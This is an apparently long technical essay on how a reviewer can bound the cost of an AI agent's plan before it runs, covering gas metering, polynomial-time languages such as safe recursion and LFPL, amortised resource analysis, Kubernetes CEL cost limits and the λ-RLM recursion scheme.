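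A plan that starts smaller plans can also keep running when one of them fails. On Ethereum, a contract that calls another passes on part of its gas, and if the second contract runs out, the nodes undo only that contract's changes. Since EIP-150, the caller has kept at least one sixty-fourth of its gas, so it can usually record the failure or try something else. If the inbox plan handed the comparisons to another agent and kept one sixty-fourth of its $20, it would have about 31 cents left when that agent ran out of money. That would pay for 34 model calls, more than enough to write the reviewer a note listing the messages the agent had compared.

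## Languages in which every program runs in polynomial time

With a gas limit, the sender may learn only at the end of a run whether the limit was high enough. Some languages instead restrict what programmers can write, so that every program the checker accepts runs in polynomial time (at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length). The inbox plan's work grows with N², which is polynomial, while the drafts plan's work grows with 2^N, which is not.

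According to *A Programming Language for Feasible Solutions* (Chen, Fu and Long, 2025), it is widely accepted in theoretical computer science that an algorithm is feasible if it runs in polynomial time. Implicit computational complexity is the study of languages whose syntax or types alone keep every program within a complexity class such as polynomial time.

Here, the length of a number is how many digits it has, so a million has length seven. A loop that runs X times takes time exponential in the length of X, because each extra digit multiplies the number of rounds by ten. The length of a list of messages, each of limited size, is proportional to the number of messages.

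### Cobham's size limit

In 1964 Alan Cobham characterised the polynomial-time functions without referring to any machine, using recursion on the digits of the input. To process 1011, a function computes its result for the empty text, then for 1, 11, 011 and 1011, using the previous result each time. The recursion takes one round per digit.

A program can be slow even if it runs only a few rounds. If each round writes the previous result twice, the result grows exponentially, as X did in the doubling program. Danner and Royer (2007) point out in *Adventures in Time and Space* that unrestricted recursion on digits can define every primitive recursive function, so it can produce towers of exponentials.

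Cobham therefore required each recursive definition to have a polynomial p such that the result for an input of length n has at most p(n) symbols. Each round then works on data of polynomial length and takes polynomial time, and there are only n rounds, so the total time is also polynomial. The doubling function fails this condition because 2^n eventually exceeds every polynomial.

The programmer must know in advance how long the results can get, and someone must confirm that this limit holds for every input. No procedure can confirm this for all definitions.

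### Safe recursion

In 1992 Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook found a way to drop the explicit limit. They divide a function's inputs into normal inputs, written before a semicolon, and safe inputs, written after it. A function may run a recursion on a normal input. It may only make small changes to a safe input, such as adding a digit or removing one, and test its last digit. Their recursion scheme is:

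```
f(empty, x; a) = g(x; a)
f(y0, x; a)    = h0(y, x; a, f(y, x; a))
f(y1, x; a)    = h1(y, x; a, f(y, x; a))
```

Here y0 means the string y with a 0 added at the end. The recursion runs on y, which is normal, and its previous result f(y, x; a) goes after the semicolon in h0 and h1. The functions h0 and h1 can therefore extend the previous result but can't run a recursion on it.

A second rule, for combining functions, lets a program put a value in a normal position only if it computed that value from normal inputs alone. Without this rule, a program could move a safe value into a normal position by passing it through another function.

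Arithmetic on numbers written as rows of strokes shows the effect. The number 3 is three strokes, so a number's length equals its value, and the function s adds one stroke:

```
add(0; y)       = y
add(x + 1; y)   = s(; add(x; y))

mult(0, y;)     = 0
mult(x + 1, y;) = add(y; mult(x, y;))
```

Addition runs a recursion on x and adds a stroke to the previous result each time. Multiplication adds y to the previous result in each round, so mult(3, 4;) goes through 0, 4, 8 and 12. The previous result goes in the second position of `add`, which is safe, so the rules accept both definitions. Repeated doubling is different:

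```
exp(0;)     = 1
exp(n + 1;) = add(exp(n;); exp(n;))
```

This would compute 2^n, but the rules don't allow it. The second line puts the previous result in the first position of `add`, which recurses on that input. Defining `double(x;) = add(x; x)` first doesn't help, because the input of `double` has to be normal too.

The rules limit the length of results, not their numerical value. In binary, 2^n is a 1 followed by n zeros, and a program can write it by adding one zero in each of n rounds.

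A program can also use the result of a finished recursion to control another one, as in `cube(x;) = mult(x, mult(x, x;);)`. The inner multiplication depends only on the normal input x, so its result may go in a normal position. Each step can raise the power of x, but the program's text contains a fixed number of these steps, whereas the number of doublings in `exp` would grow with n.

Danner and Royer turn the two groups of inputs into two types, so that an ordinary type checker can enforce the rules. Their version is stricter because the result of a recursion always has the safe type. A function that takes one normal and one safe input and returns a normal value can only return the normal input with some digits removed, or the empty string.

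### Why these rules give exactly polynomial time

Bellantoni and Cook proved that safe recursion on normal inputs defines exactly the functions computable in polynomial time.

To prove that every definition runs in polynomial time, Danner and Royer first bound the length of the results. A result is at most as long as some polynomial in the lengths of the normal inputs, plus the length of the longest safe input. Suppose that each round of a recursion adds at most q symbols to its longest safe input. The previous result is one of those safe inputs, so the length grows by at most q symbols per round. An input of k digits therefore gives a result at most (k + 1) × q symbols longer than the longest safe input, and q is itself a polynomial in k. The argument fails for `exp`, because adding the previous result to itself doubles its length instead of adding a limited amount. Once all lengths are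 polynomial, the running time is too, for the same reason as in Cobham's system.

The other direction uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol on a tape at each step. Any polynomial-time function has a Turing machine that computes it within p(n) steps, for some polynomial p. A program can simulate this machine by using recursions on its normal input to count p(n) rounds and keeping the tape as a safe value. Each round needs no further recursion, because it changes the tape only near the machine's current position. Danner and Royer call this direction "mostly an exercise in programming", but the programmer has to know p to write the recursions that count the rounds.

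The inbox plan satisfies these rules if a model call counts as one step with a reply of limited length. Both loops go through the list of messages, which is a normal input. The drafts plan fails in its first loop because each round goes through the whole list of drafts that the previous rounds built.

Chen and colleagues apply similar rules to a language with ordinary loops, called PolyC, and provide a type checker and an interpreter. A loop in PolyC can't run x times, only as many times as x has binary digits. The variable that controls a loop must also have a special type, and no loop may assign a new value to a variable of that type. This example breaks the last rule:

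```
for (i < size(z)) {
    y = x;
    for (i < size(y)) x = x + x;
}
```

Each doubling adds one binary digit to x, so each round of the outer loop doubles the number of digits in x. PolyC also omits built-in multiplication, because a loop that repeatedly squared a number would roughly double the number's length each round. Programmers can write multiplication as a loop instead.

Model calls need a further restriction if a plan feeds the reply into the next prompt. If each reply is twice as long as its prompt, a one-token draft grows to more than a billion tokens in 30 rounds. *Complete and tractable machine-independent characterizations of second-order polytime* (Hainry, Kapron and colleagues, 2022) studies programs that call external functions. In its language, each call includes a second text, and the language shortens the call's input to at most one symbol more than that text's length.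 The running time is then polynomial in the length of the program's input and in how long the external function's answers can be. For a simpler version of the language, type checking takes at most time proportional to the cube of the program's length, so a reviewer would get an answer quickly.

### LFPL: paying for each list cell

Safe recursion excludes some programs that are obviously fast, such as insertion sort. Insertion sort sorts all but the first item of a list, then inserts that item in the right place. The insertion has to recurse over the sorted list, which is itself the result of a recursion, so the rules forbid it. The insertion is harmless, though, because it returns a list only one item longer than the one it received.

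Martin Hofmann designed LFPL in 1999 to allow such programs. Its types include a special token, written ◇ and called a diamond. A program has to spend one diamond to build each cell of a list, and it gets the diamond back when it takes the cell apart. Programs can't create diamonds and can use each one only once. Insertion sort then looks like this, where `cons(d, x, rest)` is a list with first item x and d is the diamond that pays for its cell:

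```
insert(d, x, [])                = cons(d, x, [])
insert(d, x, cons(e, y, rest))  = cons(e, smaller of x and y,

insert(d, larger of x and y, rest))

sort([])               = []
sort(cons(d, x, rest)) = insert(d, x, sort(rest))
```

To sort 3, 1, 2, the program starts with the list containing only 2. It inserts 1, which takes one comparison, and then 3, which takes two. Each time `sort` takes a cell apart, it gets one diamond, which it passes to `insert` to build the new cell. The program uses x and y twice, once to find the smaller and once to find the larger, which LFPL allows because the items contain no diamonds.

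A program in LFPL can't double a number written as a row of strokes, as Glover and Hoffmann (2026) explain in *LFPL*. (Jan Hoffmann is a different researcher from Martin Hofmann.) The program needs a token, called a diamond, for each stroke it adds. It gets one diamond for each stroke it removes but needs two to add the strokes that replace it. The recursive definition of 2^n uses `double`, so it isn't available either.

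Each new list cell uses up a diamond, and programs can't create diamonds, so the lists a program holds never contain more cells in total than its inputs did. Every recursion on a list therefore runs at most n rounds, where n is the total size of the inputs, and recursions nested to a fixed depth run at most a fixed power of n rounds in total. The body of a recursion also can't use variables from outside, because it could then reuse one outside diamond to build a new cell in every round.

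The ban on growth does not by itself guarantee polynomial running time. Hofmann found that if LFPL allowed unrestricted recursion, its halting programs could solve every problem solvable in exponential time. A program could then always halt, never use more list cells than it started with, and still take 2^n steps.

Copying functions causes the same problem. If LFPL let programs mark a function as reusable, a recursion on a list could start with a function f and, in each round, replace the current function with one that applies it twice. For a list of 30 cells, the final function would apply f more than a billion times, even though no list had grown.

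Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, has such a mark, written "!". A proof in this logic can use an assumption only once unless the assumption carries the mark. Since proofs correspond to programs, restricting the mark gives other languages for polynomial time. In bounded linear logic, each mark comes with a polynomial that limits how many times the program can use the marked value, so the programmer states a limit explicitly, as in Cobham's system. Light linear logic instead restricts how marked parts of a program can nest, and the depth of nesting determines the power of n in the running time. Hainry and colleagues list light logic and the related soft linear logic beside safe recursion among the main methods for polynomial time.

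LFPL covers every polynomial-time function whose result is no longer than its input. It can't double a list, though doubling takes only linear time. Glover and Hoffmann show that LFPL can also compute functions with longer results if the program returns them in another form. A program can store data inside a function without using diamonds and needs diamonds only to read it. With n diamonds, it can therefore store and retrieve any polynomial number of items.

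### A cost polynomial for each program

Glover and Hoffmann checked the main theorems about LFPL in the proof assistant Istari, using about 7,000 lines of code. While preparing this work, they found errors in Hofmann's 2002 proof that LFPL covers all these functions. For example, his simulated tape has no room when the input is very short. Treating those few inputs separately would fix this, but Glover and Hoffmann replaced the tape with a simpler construction.

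More usefully for a reviewer, their proof builds a cost polynomial for every program from its text. A person first assigns a cost to each operation, such as reading a variable or calling a function. The rules then combine these costs:

- Applying one expression to another costs the sum of their polynomials plus the cost of a call.
- A choice between two branches costs the polynomial of the test, plus the cost of choosing, plus a polynomial at least as large as that of either branch.
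- A recursion costs the polynomials of its list expression and its base case, plus n times the polynomial of its body, with a fixed charge for each round.

If each function call and each recursion round counts as one step and nothing else counts, reversing a list takes at most 2n + 4 steps, where n is the number of diamonds in the inputs. For 5,000 items, the bound is 10,004 steps.

Insertion sort shows where such a bound becomes loose. Suppose we count only comparisons. The body of `insert` makes one comparison, so the polynomial for `insert` is n. The body of `sort` contains `insert`, so the polynomial for `sort` is n × n = n². The program makes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, since the list it inserts into is short at first. The rule uses the full length in every round, so its bound is a little over twice the true number.

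The proof covers cost in the paper's formal model of LFPL. The step from this model to a real machine uses standard methods, which the paper describes but which were not checked in Istari.

### Polynomial-time programs that a checker must refuse

Safe recursion rejects some fast programs, such as insertion sort, and any other set of rules would also reject some. Each of these languages has at least one program for every function it covers, but leaves out some of the fast programs for that function.

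A result in Hájek's *Arithmetical hierarchy and complexity of computation* (1979) implies that no procedure, even one that may run forever, can list exactly the Turing machines that run in polynomial time. If a language has a checker, a computer can list its programs by generating all possible texts in order and keeping those that pass. So no language with a checker can contain exactly the polynomial-time programs.

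No procedure can list exactly the programs that run in polynomial time, for much the same reason as with LOOP programs. Given any program Q, we can write a program that, on an input of length n, runs Q for n steps and then counts to 2^n if Q has halted. This program takes polynomial time exactly when Q never halts. If a procedure could list exactly the polynomial-time programs, we could run Q beside it until either Q halted or this program appeared in the list, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

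Fixing the polynomial's exponent in advance doesn't help. A discussion on a mathematicians' mailing list, *Polynomial Turing machines*, quotes Hájek's remark that his result also holds for linear and quadratic time.

These languages can express every polynomial-time function, so a programmer can always replace a refused polynomial-time program with an accepted one that computes the same function. But the general method is to simulate the refused program for p(n) steps, where the polynomial p bounds its running time, so the programmer has to know p already. An agent that can work out p for its plan could give it to the reviewer directly.

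### Loops that can't stop early

Languages with only fixed-count loops can likewise compute some functions without being able to express every algorithm for them. The natural way to find the smaller of two numbers, using only steps of one, is to lower both until one reaches zero. For 1 and 1,000 this takes a single round. In *On Primitive Recursive Algorithms and the Greatest Common Divisor Function*, Moschovakis (2003) states a consequence of a theorem about primitive recursion that Loïc Colson proved in 1991. For any primitive recursive definition of the minimum, either min(1, 1000) or min(1000, 1) takes at least 1,000 steps. This is because the definition fixes in advance which input to count down, and for some pairs that is the larger one.

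More powerful basic operations don't close the gap. Moschovakis considers computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers using addition, subtraction, halving, comparisons and a test for even numbers, each counted as one step. Stein's algorithm halves even numbers and subtracts the smaller from the larger when both are odd, and doubling the numbers adds only a few rounds. Moschovakis proves that every primitive recursive definition of the greatest common divisor from these operations has infinitely many inputs on which the number of steps grows in proportion to the numbers. He leaves the question open for Euclid's algorithm, which uses remainders.

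An instruction that leaves a loop early solves the problem for the minimum. Andary, Patrou and Valarcher (2010), in *A representation theorem for primitive recursive algorithms*, add `exit` to a version of the LOOP language that also has subtraction and "if":

```
result = x
rest = y
LOOP x
    rest = rest − 1
    if rest = 0:
        result = y
        exit
END
```

For x = 1,000 and y = 1, this program stops in the first round. Without `exit`, it would return the same answer after 1,000 rounds. The authors prove that `exit` doesn't let the language compute any new functions, because a program can set a flag instead and skip the work in the remaining rounds. They also prove that any algorithm, in their formal sense, with a primitive recursive running time has a version with `exit` that is slower by at most a constant factor. *The efficiency of primitive recursive functions* (Matos, 2013)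 considers adding an early exit, a conditional early exit and an instruction that subtracts one from a number. *Algorithmically Expressive, Always-Terminating Model for Reversible Computation* (2024) credits Matos with showing that the last two solve the problem.

For an agent's plan, the flag is usually good enough. Suppose a plan uses a model to search 5,000 messages for one with an invoice. If the loop calls the model in every round, the 5,000 calls cost up to $45. If the plan sets a flag when it finds an invoice and then stops calling the model, it may make only one call, at $0.009. The other 4,999 rounds only check the flag and take microseconds. In either case the reviewer has to allow for $45, because the invoice might be in the last message or in none.

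### What a reviewer learns

A polynomial-time checker accepts or rejects a plan for all input sizes at once. It accepts the inbox plan whether there are 50 messages or 5,000, and it also accepts a plan that compares every group of three summaries. It rejects the drafts plan even for ten sentences.

| Plan | Verdict | Model calls | Cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts, 10 sentences | refused | 1,024 | $9.22 |
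| Inbox, 50 messages | accepted | 1,275 | $11.48 |
| Inbox, 5,000 messages | accepted | 12,502,500 | about $112,500 |
| Groups of three, 5,000 messages | accepted | 20.8 billion | about $187 million |

The checker rejects the cheapest plan in the table and accepts the most expensive. A polynomial bound can have any power of N and any constant factor. Even a linear plan could cost up to $450,000 for 50 messages if it summarised each message a million times.

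Chen and colleagues concede that polynomial time doesn't fully predict practical speed and give two examples. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm multiplies large tables of numbers in polynomial time, but its constant factor is so large that nobody uses it. The simplex algorithm, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources, takes exponential time in the worst case but is usually fast.

The verdict still has some use because it rules out, before the run, plans like the drafts plan, in which each extra item doubles the bill. But a reviewer who doesn't know the degree of the polynomial can't estimate the cost of a full run from a trial. A trial on 50 messages might cost $10, and a run on 5,000 could then cost $1,000 if the plan is linear or $10 million if it is cubic.

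The cost polynomial in Glover and Hoffmann's proof answers this objection because it fixes both the power and the constants. Suppose somebody rewrites the inbox plan in LFPL. The plan summarises each message, compares it with all the earlier ones, as insertion sort does, and keeps a group number for each message. LFPL has no model calls, so it would need a new operation with a fixed cost and a reply of limited length. This shouldn't invalidate the proof, but their paper doesn't cover it. If a model call costs 1 and everything else is free, the summaries contribute n and the comparisons n², for a total of n² + n calls. At $0.009 per call, the bound is $22.95 for 50 messages and $225,045 for 5,000. A reviewer who knows the number of messages can compute these figures, which are exactly twice the true ceiling.

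The bound is looser for other plans. If a plan calls the model only for messages with attachments, the polynomial still counts a call for every message, because it always assumes the more expensive branch. The polynomial also has only one variable, the total size of all the inputs. Suppose a plan uses two nested recursions to compare each of 5,000 messages with each of 20 categories. The inputs have 5,020 cells, so the bound is 5,020², or about 25.2 million calls, which would cost almost $227,000. The plan makes only 100,000 calls, for at most $900. A formula with separate variables for messages and categories would give the right figure, and amortised analysis, which grew partly out of LFPL, can track the two lists separately.

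## Computing a cost formula from the program text

In 2003 Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost published a method, now known as automatic amortised resource analysis, that derives a cost formula from the program text without running the program. This is called static cost analysis. Unlike LFPL's cost polynomial, their formulas had a separate variable for each list. The formulas were linear, so they could include the sum of the number of messages and the number of categories but not their product. Jan Hoffmann and others extended the method to polynomials in 2010 and to products of different lists' sizes in 2011. With products, the formula for comparing each of 5,000 messages with each of 20 categories correctly gives 100,000 calls.

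### Paying in advance

The analysis assigns the input a number of units, called potential, and each model call uses up one unit. If the units never run out, the program can't make more calls than the number of units the input started with. These units exist only in the analysis, not in the running program.

Assigning a resource allowance to each piece of data gives better bounds than multiplying the number of rounds by the resource use of the worst round. Suppose a plan goes through an inbox and adds each message to a pending list. Whenever it reaches a message marked urgent, it makes one model call for every pending message and empties the list. With 5,000 messages, one round can make up to 5,000 calls, and multiplying by 5,000 rounds gives 25 million calls, or $225,000. But each message is added to the list only once, so the plan makes at most 5,000 calls, for at most $45. The analysis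 finds the lower figure by giving each message an allowance of one call, which stays with the message until the call is made. This analysis is called "amortised" because it spreads the calls made in one round over the rounds that added those messages to the list.

### The inbox plan as a set of inequalities

The method works on functions that call themselves, so the inbox plan's loops must be written that way. The notation `a :: rest` means a list whose first item is `a` and whose remaining items are `rest`.

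```
plan(messages) = summarise_all(messages); compare_all(messages)

summarise_all([])        = done
summarise_all(m :: rest) = summary[m] = model("Summarise", m)
                           summarise_all(rest)

compare_all([])          = done
compare_all(a :: rest)   = compare_one(a, rest)
                           compare_all(rest)

compare_one(a, [])        = done
compare_one(a, b :: rest) = same[a, b] = model("Same matter?",

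summary[a], summary[b])
                            compare_one(a, rest)
```

The analysis gives each function's list an unknown amount of potential, then works out how much the function needs. In `summarise_all`, each message carries s units. Every round takes one message off the list and makes one call, so s must be at least 1. By the same argument, c must be at least 1 in `compare_one`, where each message in the list carries c units.

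In `compare_all`, each message carries x units and each pair of messages carries y. When the function removes the first of n messages from the list, it breaks up n − 1 pairs. The y units from each broken pair go to its remaining message, which then has x + y. That message needs c units for `compare_one` and x for the next round of `compare_all`, so x + y must be at least c + x. The other pairs keep their units for later rounds. LFPL would not allow a program to use `rest` twice like this, but this analysis does, by dividing the units between the two uses.

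| Function | Potential in its list | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `summarise_all` | s per message | s ≥ 1 |
| `compare_one` | c per message | c ≥ 1 |
| `compare_all` | x per message, y per pair | x + y ≥ c + x |
| `plan` | p per message, q per pair | p ≥ s + x and q ≥ y |

No condition multiplies one unknown by another, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the smallest values that satisfy them all. In this solution, x is 0 and every other unknown is 1. The plan therefore needs one unit per message and one per pair of messages, which is N + N(N−1)/2 = N(N+1)/2 calls. This is the exact number, whereas the rules for LFPL gave twice as many.

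The 1 in the first two conditions stands for one call. Replacing it with $0.009, or with different prices for summaries and comparisons, gives a formula in dollars. The same method can count emails if each email counts as 1 and everything else as 0.

The solver finds no solution for the drafts plan, which doubles its list of drafts for each optional sentence. After the last sentence, every draft needs one unit to cover its scoring. Each round turns one draft into two, so a draft with d units at the start of a round has to supply d units to each of two drafts at the end. This requires d ≥ 2d, which is impossible if d is at least 1. The sentences can't supply the missing units either, because their potential is a polynomial in N and the plan needs 2^N units. In 2020 David Kahn and Jan Hoffmann extended the method to exponential potential, which can produce a formula for some programs of this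 kind.

A failure doesn't prove that a plan needs a lot of time or other resources. The person running the analysis chooses the highest power that the formula may contain, and a higher power might have worked. The analysis also tracks list sizes more easily than numeric values, so it can miss a bound that depends on arithmetic.

### A cap on N

The reviewer has to know N to turn N(N+1)/2 into a dollar amount. The plan can start with a free check, like the one in the version with fuel, that stops the run if the list has more than 50 messages. The formula then gives at most 1,275 calls, so the reviewer knows before the run that the plan will cost at most $11.48 for any mailbox, as long as no call costs more than $0.009.

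### When a procedure always finds the answer

Amortised analysis can fail on a program that has a polynomial bound. Meyer and Ritchie's undecidability theorem rules out a perfect method for LOOP programs, but researchers have found perfect methods for weaker languages. One such language has whole-number variables that programs can copy, add and multiply, a `choose` command that may run either of two blocks, and a loop that repeats its block at most X times. For this language, a 2008 algorithm by Amir Ben-Amram, Neil Jones and Lars Kristiansen decides whether a variable's final value stays within a polynomial of the inputs. *Flowchart Programs, Regular Expressions, and Decidability of Polynomial Growth-Rate* extends the result to programs that jump arbitrarily between instructions, provided each loop has a stated limit. The algorithm itself runs in polynomial time.

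The algorithm records how each variable's new value depends on the old values, distinguishing between copying a value, adding something to it, multiplying it, and making it grow exponentially. If a loop contains `C = C + M`, the old C appears once in the new C, so N rounds make N additions. If the loop contains `X = X + X`, the old X appears twice, so N rounds multiply it by 2^N. The algorithm combines the effect of the loop's block with itself until no new dependencies appear. If some variable then depends on a multiple of itself, its value can grow exponentially. In this language, no variable grows at a rate between polynomial and exponential, so a variable without a polynomial bound can grow at least exponentially.

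The language has to leave out exact tests, such as checking whether two variables are equal, and loops that run exactly X times, though ordinary programs contain both. Either would make the question undecidable again. In a LOOP program, subtracting one from a number depends on a loop running exactly X times, and programs can use that subtraction to build tests and simulate other programs. A loop that may stop early can't do this reliably.

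To apply the method to a real plan, a translator has to replace every "if" with `choose`, which discards the condition. The result is still a valid upper bound, but it can be too high. For example, a plan that runs the drafts loop only when there are at most ten sentences can't cost more than $9.22, but the method would give exponential growth because it allows for the loop running on any number of sentences.

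A yes-or-no answer doesn't give the reviewer a formula. In 2019 Ben-Amram and Hamilton, in *Tight Worst-Case Bounds for Polynomial Loop Programs*, described an algorithm that finds one for the structured version of this language whenever a polynomial bound exists. One of their examples happens to count the inbox plan's calls:

```
loop N times:
    X2 = X2 + X1
    X3 = X3 + X2
```

If X1 starts at 1 and the others at 0, X2 is the number of messages handled so far and X3 is the number of calls. The algorithm computes an upper bound of about x3 + N·x2 + N²·x1 on the final value of X3, where x1, x2 and x3 are the starting values. Here that bound is N², and the exact number of calls is N(N+1)/2.

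Ben-Amram and Hamilton guarantee that their formula is within a constant factor of the true worst case, but they leave out the factor. When a reviewer sees N², the true worst case could be half of N² or a thousand times N². With 5,000 messages, the cost could be about $112,500 or $225 million. They say that the algorithm could be extended to compute the factors, but it would be more complicated.

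Their algorithm also keeps bounds on different variables together. Suppose a block either leaves X and Y alone or swaps them, so their sum stays the same. An analysis that recorded only that each variable is at most the larger of the two starting values would allow the sum to be up to twice that value, and in an enclosing loop such an error could grow with every round. Ben-Amram and Hamilton therefore keep a list of possible outcomes, each with a bound for every variable.

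### Kubernetes: refusing a rule before it runs

Kubernetes uses a simpler kind of analysis, which relies on limits that users declare. An administrator can define a new kind of record and attach validation rules to it, for example that no two entries in a list may have the same name. The rules are written in Google's Common Expression Language (CEL), which has no recursion or open-ended loops. Its only loops go through the items of a list, and they can be nested. The Kubernetes server runs the rules whenever someone saves such a record, so a slow rule could hold up the whole system.

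The server estimates the worst-case cost of each rule when the administrator submits the definition, before any records exist. For a loop, it multiplies the cost of the body by the maximum length of the list, which the definition sets in `maxItems`. Similar settings limit the length of text and the number of entries in a table. If the estimate exceeds a fixed limit, the server rejects the definition. The error message gives the factor by which the rule exceeds the limit and suggests declaring maximum sizes.

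If the definition doesn't state a maximum length for a list, the server assumes the largest list that could fit in a request of about 3 megabytes. A list of one-digit numbers separated by commas could have about 1.5 million items, and comparing every item with every other would take more than two trillion comparisons. With `maxItems` set to 100, it takes 10,000. The server would refuse the same rule without the declared maximum.

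These estimates are reliable because the server enforces the maximum, so nobody can save a record with 101 items. Kubernetes also tracks how much computation each rule uses as it runs and stops any rule that exceeds a second limit, in case the estimate was wrong.

A system that runs agents' plans could apply the same policy to the inbox plan with a limit of $20.

| Maximum declared in the plan | Cost, at most | Decision |
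|---|---|---|
| 50 messages | $11.48 | accept |
| 66 messages | $19.90 | accept |
| 67 messages | $20.50 | refuse |
| 5,000 messages | about $112,500 | refuse |
| none | depends on the largest possible mailbox | refuse |

With gas metering, the 5,000-message run would spend the whole $20 on summaries. Here the system refuses the run before it spends anything. However, it also refuses a plan that declares 5,000 messages when the mailbox contains only 50. The agent can avoid this by counting the messages first and declaring that number.

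### Gas formulas and execution times

An Ethereum sender who relies on a trial run may set the gas limit too low. Static gas analysers are meant to prevent this. GASTAP, which Albert, Gordillo and colleagues described in 2018, computes an upper bound on the gas used by each user-callable function in a smart contract. It reconstructs the possible paths through the contract's instructions, turns the loops into equations and solves these to get a formula in terms of the sizes of the function's inputs and of the contract's stored data. If the sender's gas limit is at least as high as the bound, the call can't run out of gas.

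Such a bound would have kept the contract from running out of gas after somebody reset its storage location following the trial run. A static analyser can't determine what the location will hold, so its bound has to cover the case that uses more gas. That bound, 41,014 gas, would have been enough.

A correct cost formula can still mislead if its variables change before the program runs. Suppose a contract sends money to everyone on a stored list, and its gas formula depends on the length of the list. A sender looks up the length, computes the gas and submits the transaction. If ten more people join the list before the transaction runs, the sender will have computed the gas from an outdated length.

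Engineers who build control systems for aircraft and cars have a similar problem with time, because a program that adjusts the brakes must finish within a few milliseconds. They use tools for worst-case execution time analysis, which Reinhard Wilhelm and colleagues surveyed in 2008. Such a tool first finds a limit on how many times each loop can repeat, or the programmer supplies one. It then works out how long each short stretch of instructions can take on a particular processor. This depends on whether the data is already in the processor's fast cache, and the tool assumes that it isn't unless it can prove that it is. Finally, the tool uses integer linear programming to find the slowest path through the program. Airbus has used one such tool, aiT, on flight-control software. The result applies only to the processor that the tool models, just as a gas bound applies only to one price list.

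### Functions passed as arguments

Mannucci and Thuro's type system checks a program's cost bound against its budget. Each rule computes the bound for an expression from the bounds of its parts. For example, the bound for an "if" is the bound for its test plus the larger of its branches' bounds. A bound can combine time, memory and depth, and the checker then compares all three with the budget at once.

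Their theorem covers only programs without recursion, so it leaves out every loop whose length depends on the input, including both loops of the inbox plan. To handle recursion, they write the function in the proof assistant Lean and prove a bound for it separately. For example, they give a bound of log₂ n + 5 steps, rounded up, for binary search, which looks for an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. A person has to propose and prove this formula because the type system doesn't find it.

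Even without recursion, the rules as printed can give a bound that is too low. The problem arises when a program passes one function to another:

```
h(x)     = x
g(x)     = h(x)
twice(f) = (f(1), f(1))

twice(g)
```

Suppose each function call costs 1. The rules give the body of `twice` a bound of 2 and the body of `g` a bound of 1, and add 1 for calling `twice`, for a total bound of 4. But the run calls `twice` once, `g` twice and `h` twice, for a total of 5. The rules count the body of `g` only once, where the program passes `g` to `twice`, but `twice` runs it two times. The gap can be much larger. If a function calls its argument 100 times, and the argument makes 100 calls each time, the rules give a bound of 201, but the run makes 10,101 calls.

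The proof relies on a lemma that replacing a variable with a value never changes the bound. This holds for numbers but not for functions, which do more work when called. Amortised analysis avoids the error by making the cost of a call part of the function's type, so the bound for `twice` includes that cost for every use of `f`. Agents' plans often pass functions around, for instance by giving a summarising function to an operation that applies it to every message, so a cost checker for plans must handle them correctly.

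Mannucci and Thuro also check code automatically for changes in cost, using a score based on the size and nesting of the program's text. They point out that nothing connects this score to the formal bound, so it can help detect a sudden increase but can't guarantee a limit.

### λ-RLM: a fixed recursion around a model

Agents often have to read texts longer than a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. A recursive language model, a design by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, stores the text as a variable in a programming session. The model writes code to look at parts of the text and call a model on each part, reads the results, and writes more code until it decides it has finished. Nobody can derive a cost formula before the run, because the code doesn't exist yet.

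λ-RLM, which Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, propose as a replacement, does not let the model write code. It has a small library of operations, called combinators, that split a text, apply a function to every piece, discard irrelevant pieces and combine results. All of them except the model call are ordinary code that always halts. If the text is too long for the context window, λ-RLM works as follows:

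1. A single model call looks at the beginning of the text and picks the type of task from a fixed menu, such as searching, counting or summarising.
2. An ordinary program, the planner, chooses how many pieces to make at each split (k), the length at which to stop splitting (τ) and the rule for merging results.
3. The system runs a recursive function with these settings:

```
solve(text):
    if length(text) ≤ τ: return model(text)
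    pieces = split(text, k)
    return merge(solve(piece) for each piece)
```

The function halts because each piece is shorter than the text it came from. If d rounds of splitting bring the pieces down to length τ, there are k^d pieces at the end, and the function calls the model once on each. One more call picks the task, for a total of k^d + 1 calls.

For example, take a text of 128,000 tokens, a model with a window of 32,000 tokens, k = 2 and τ = 8,000. The pieces have 64,000 tokens after the first split, then 32,000, 16,000 and 8,000. Four rounds produce 2^4 = 16 pieces, so the system makes 17 calls. A text of 130,000 tokens needs a fifth round, because four would leave pieces of 8,125 tokens. The system then makes 33 calls, and the pieces are about half as long. The number of input tokens hardly changes, but the model writes almost twice as many replies.

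At the report's illustrative prices, a call with 8,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.021, so the 16 calls on the pieces cost $0.336. Roy and colleagues also derive a price formula, but it uses the expected length of a reply. If the planner expects 500 tokens and the replies have 2,000, the same 16 calls cost $0.576. The formula therefore only estimates the price, even though the number of calls is limited. To limit the price as well, the system would have to cap the length of each reply and use that cap in the formula.

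The count of k^d + 1 is also correct only if ordinary code merges the results. Ordinary code can merge counts by adding them, but a summary task uses another model call to merge partial summaries. Splitting a text into 16 pieces takes 15 splits, and if the merge for each split calls the model, the total rises from 17 calls to 32. The system's cost estimate includes one merge for each round of splitting, which would be 4 merges instead of 15. Discarding irrelevant pieces, as the search tasks do, lowers the number of calls.

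Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM, which restricts the model in this way, with free-form recursion on four kinds of task, using nine open-weight models. λ-RLM was more accurate in 29 of the 36 comparisons. Its average accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 26.1% for free-form recursion, and it was about four times as fast. In one worked example with a text of 131,000 tokens, λ-RLM made 6 calls and cost $0.17, while the free-form method cost $1.12 and gave the wrong answer.

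Six of λ-RLM's seven losses were with the strongest group of models, where it and free-form recursion each won 6 of 12 comparisons. Four were on questions about program code, where free-form recursion let the models split files by function or reread a section. With Llama 3.1 405B, free-form recursion answered 62.1% of these questions correctly and λ-RLM answered 55.7%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. More capable models might lose more from the restriction, but the formula for the number of calls would not change.

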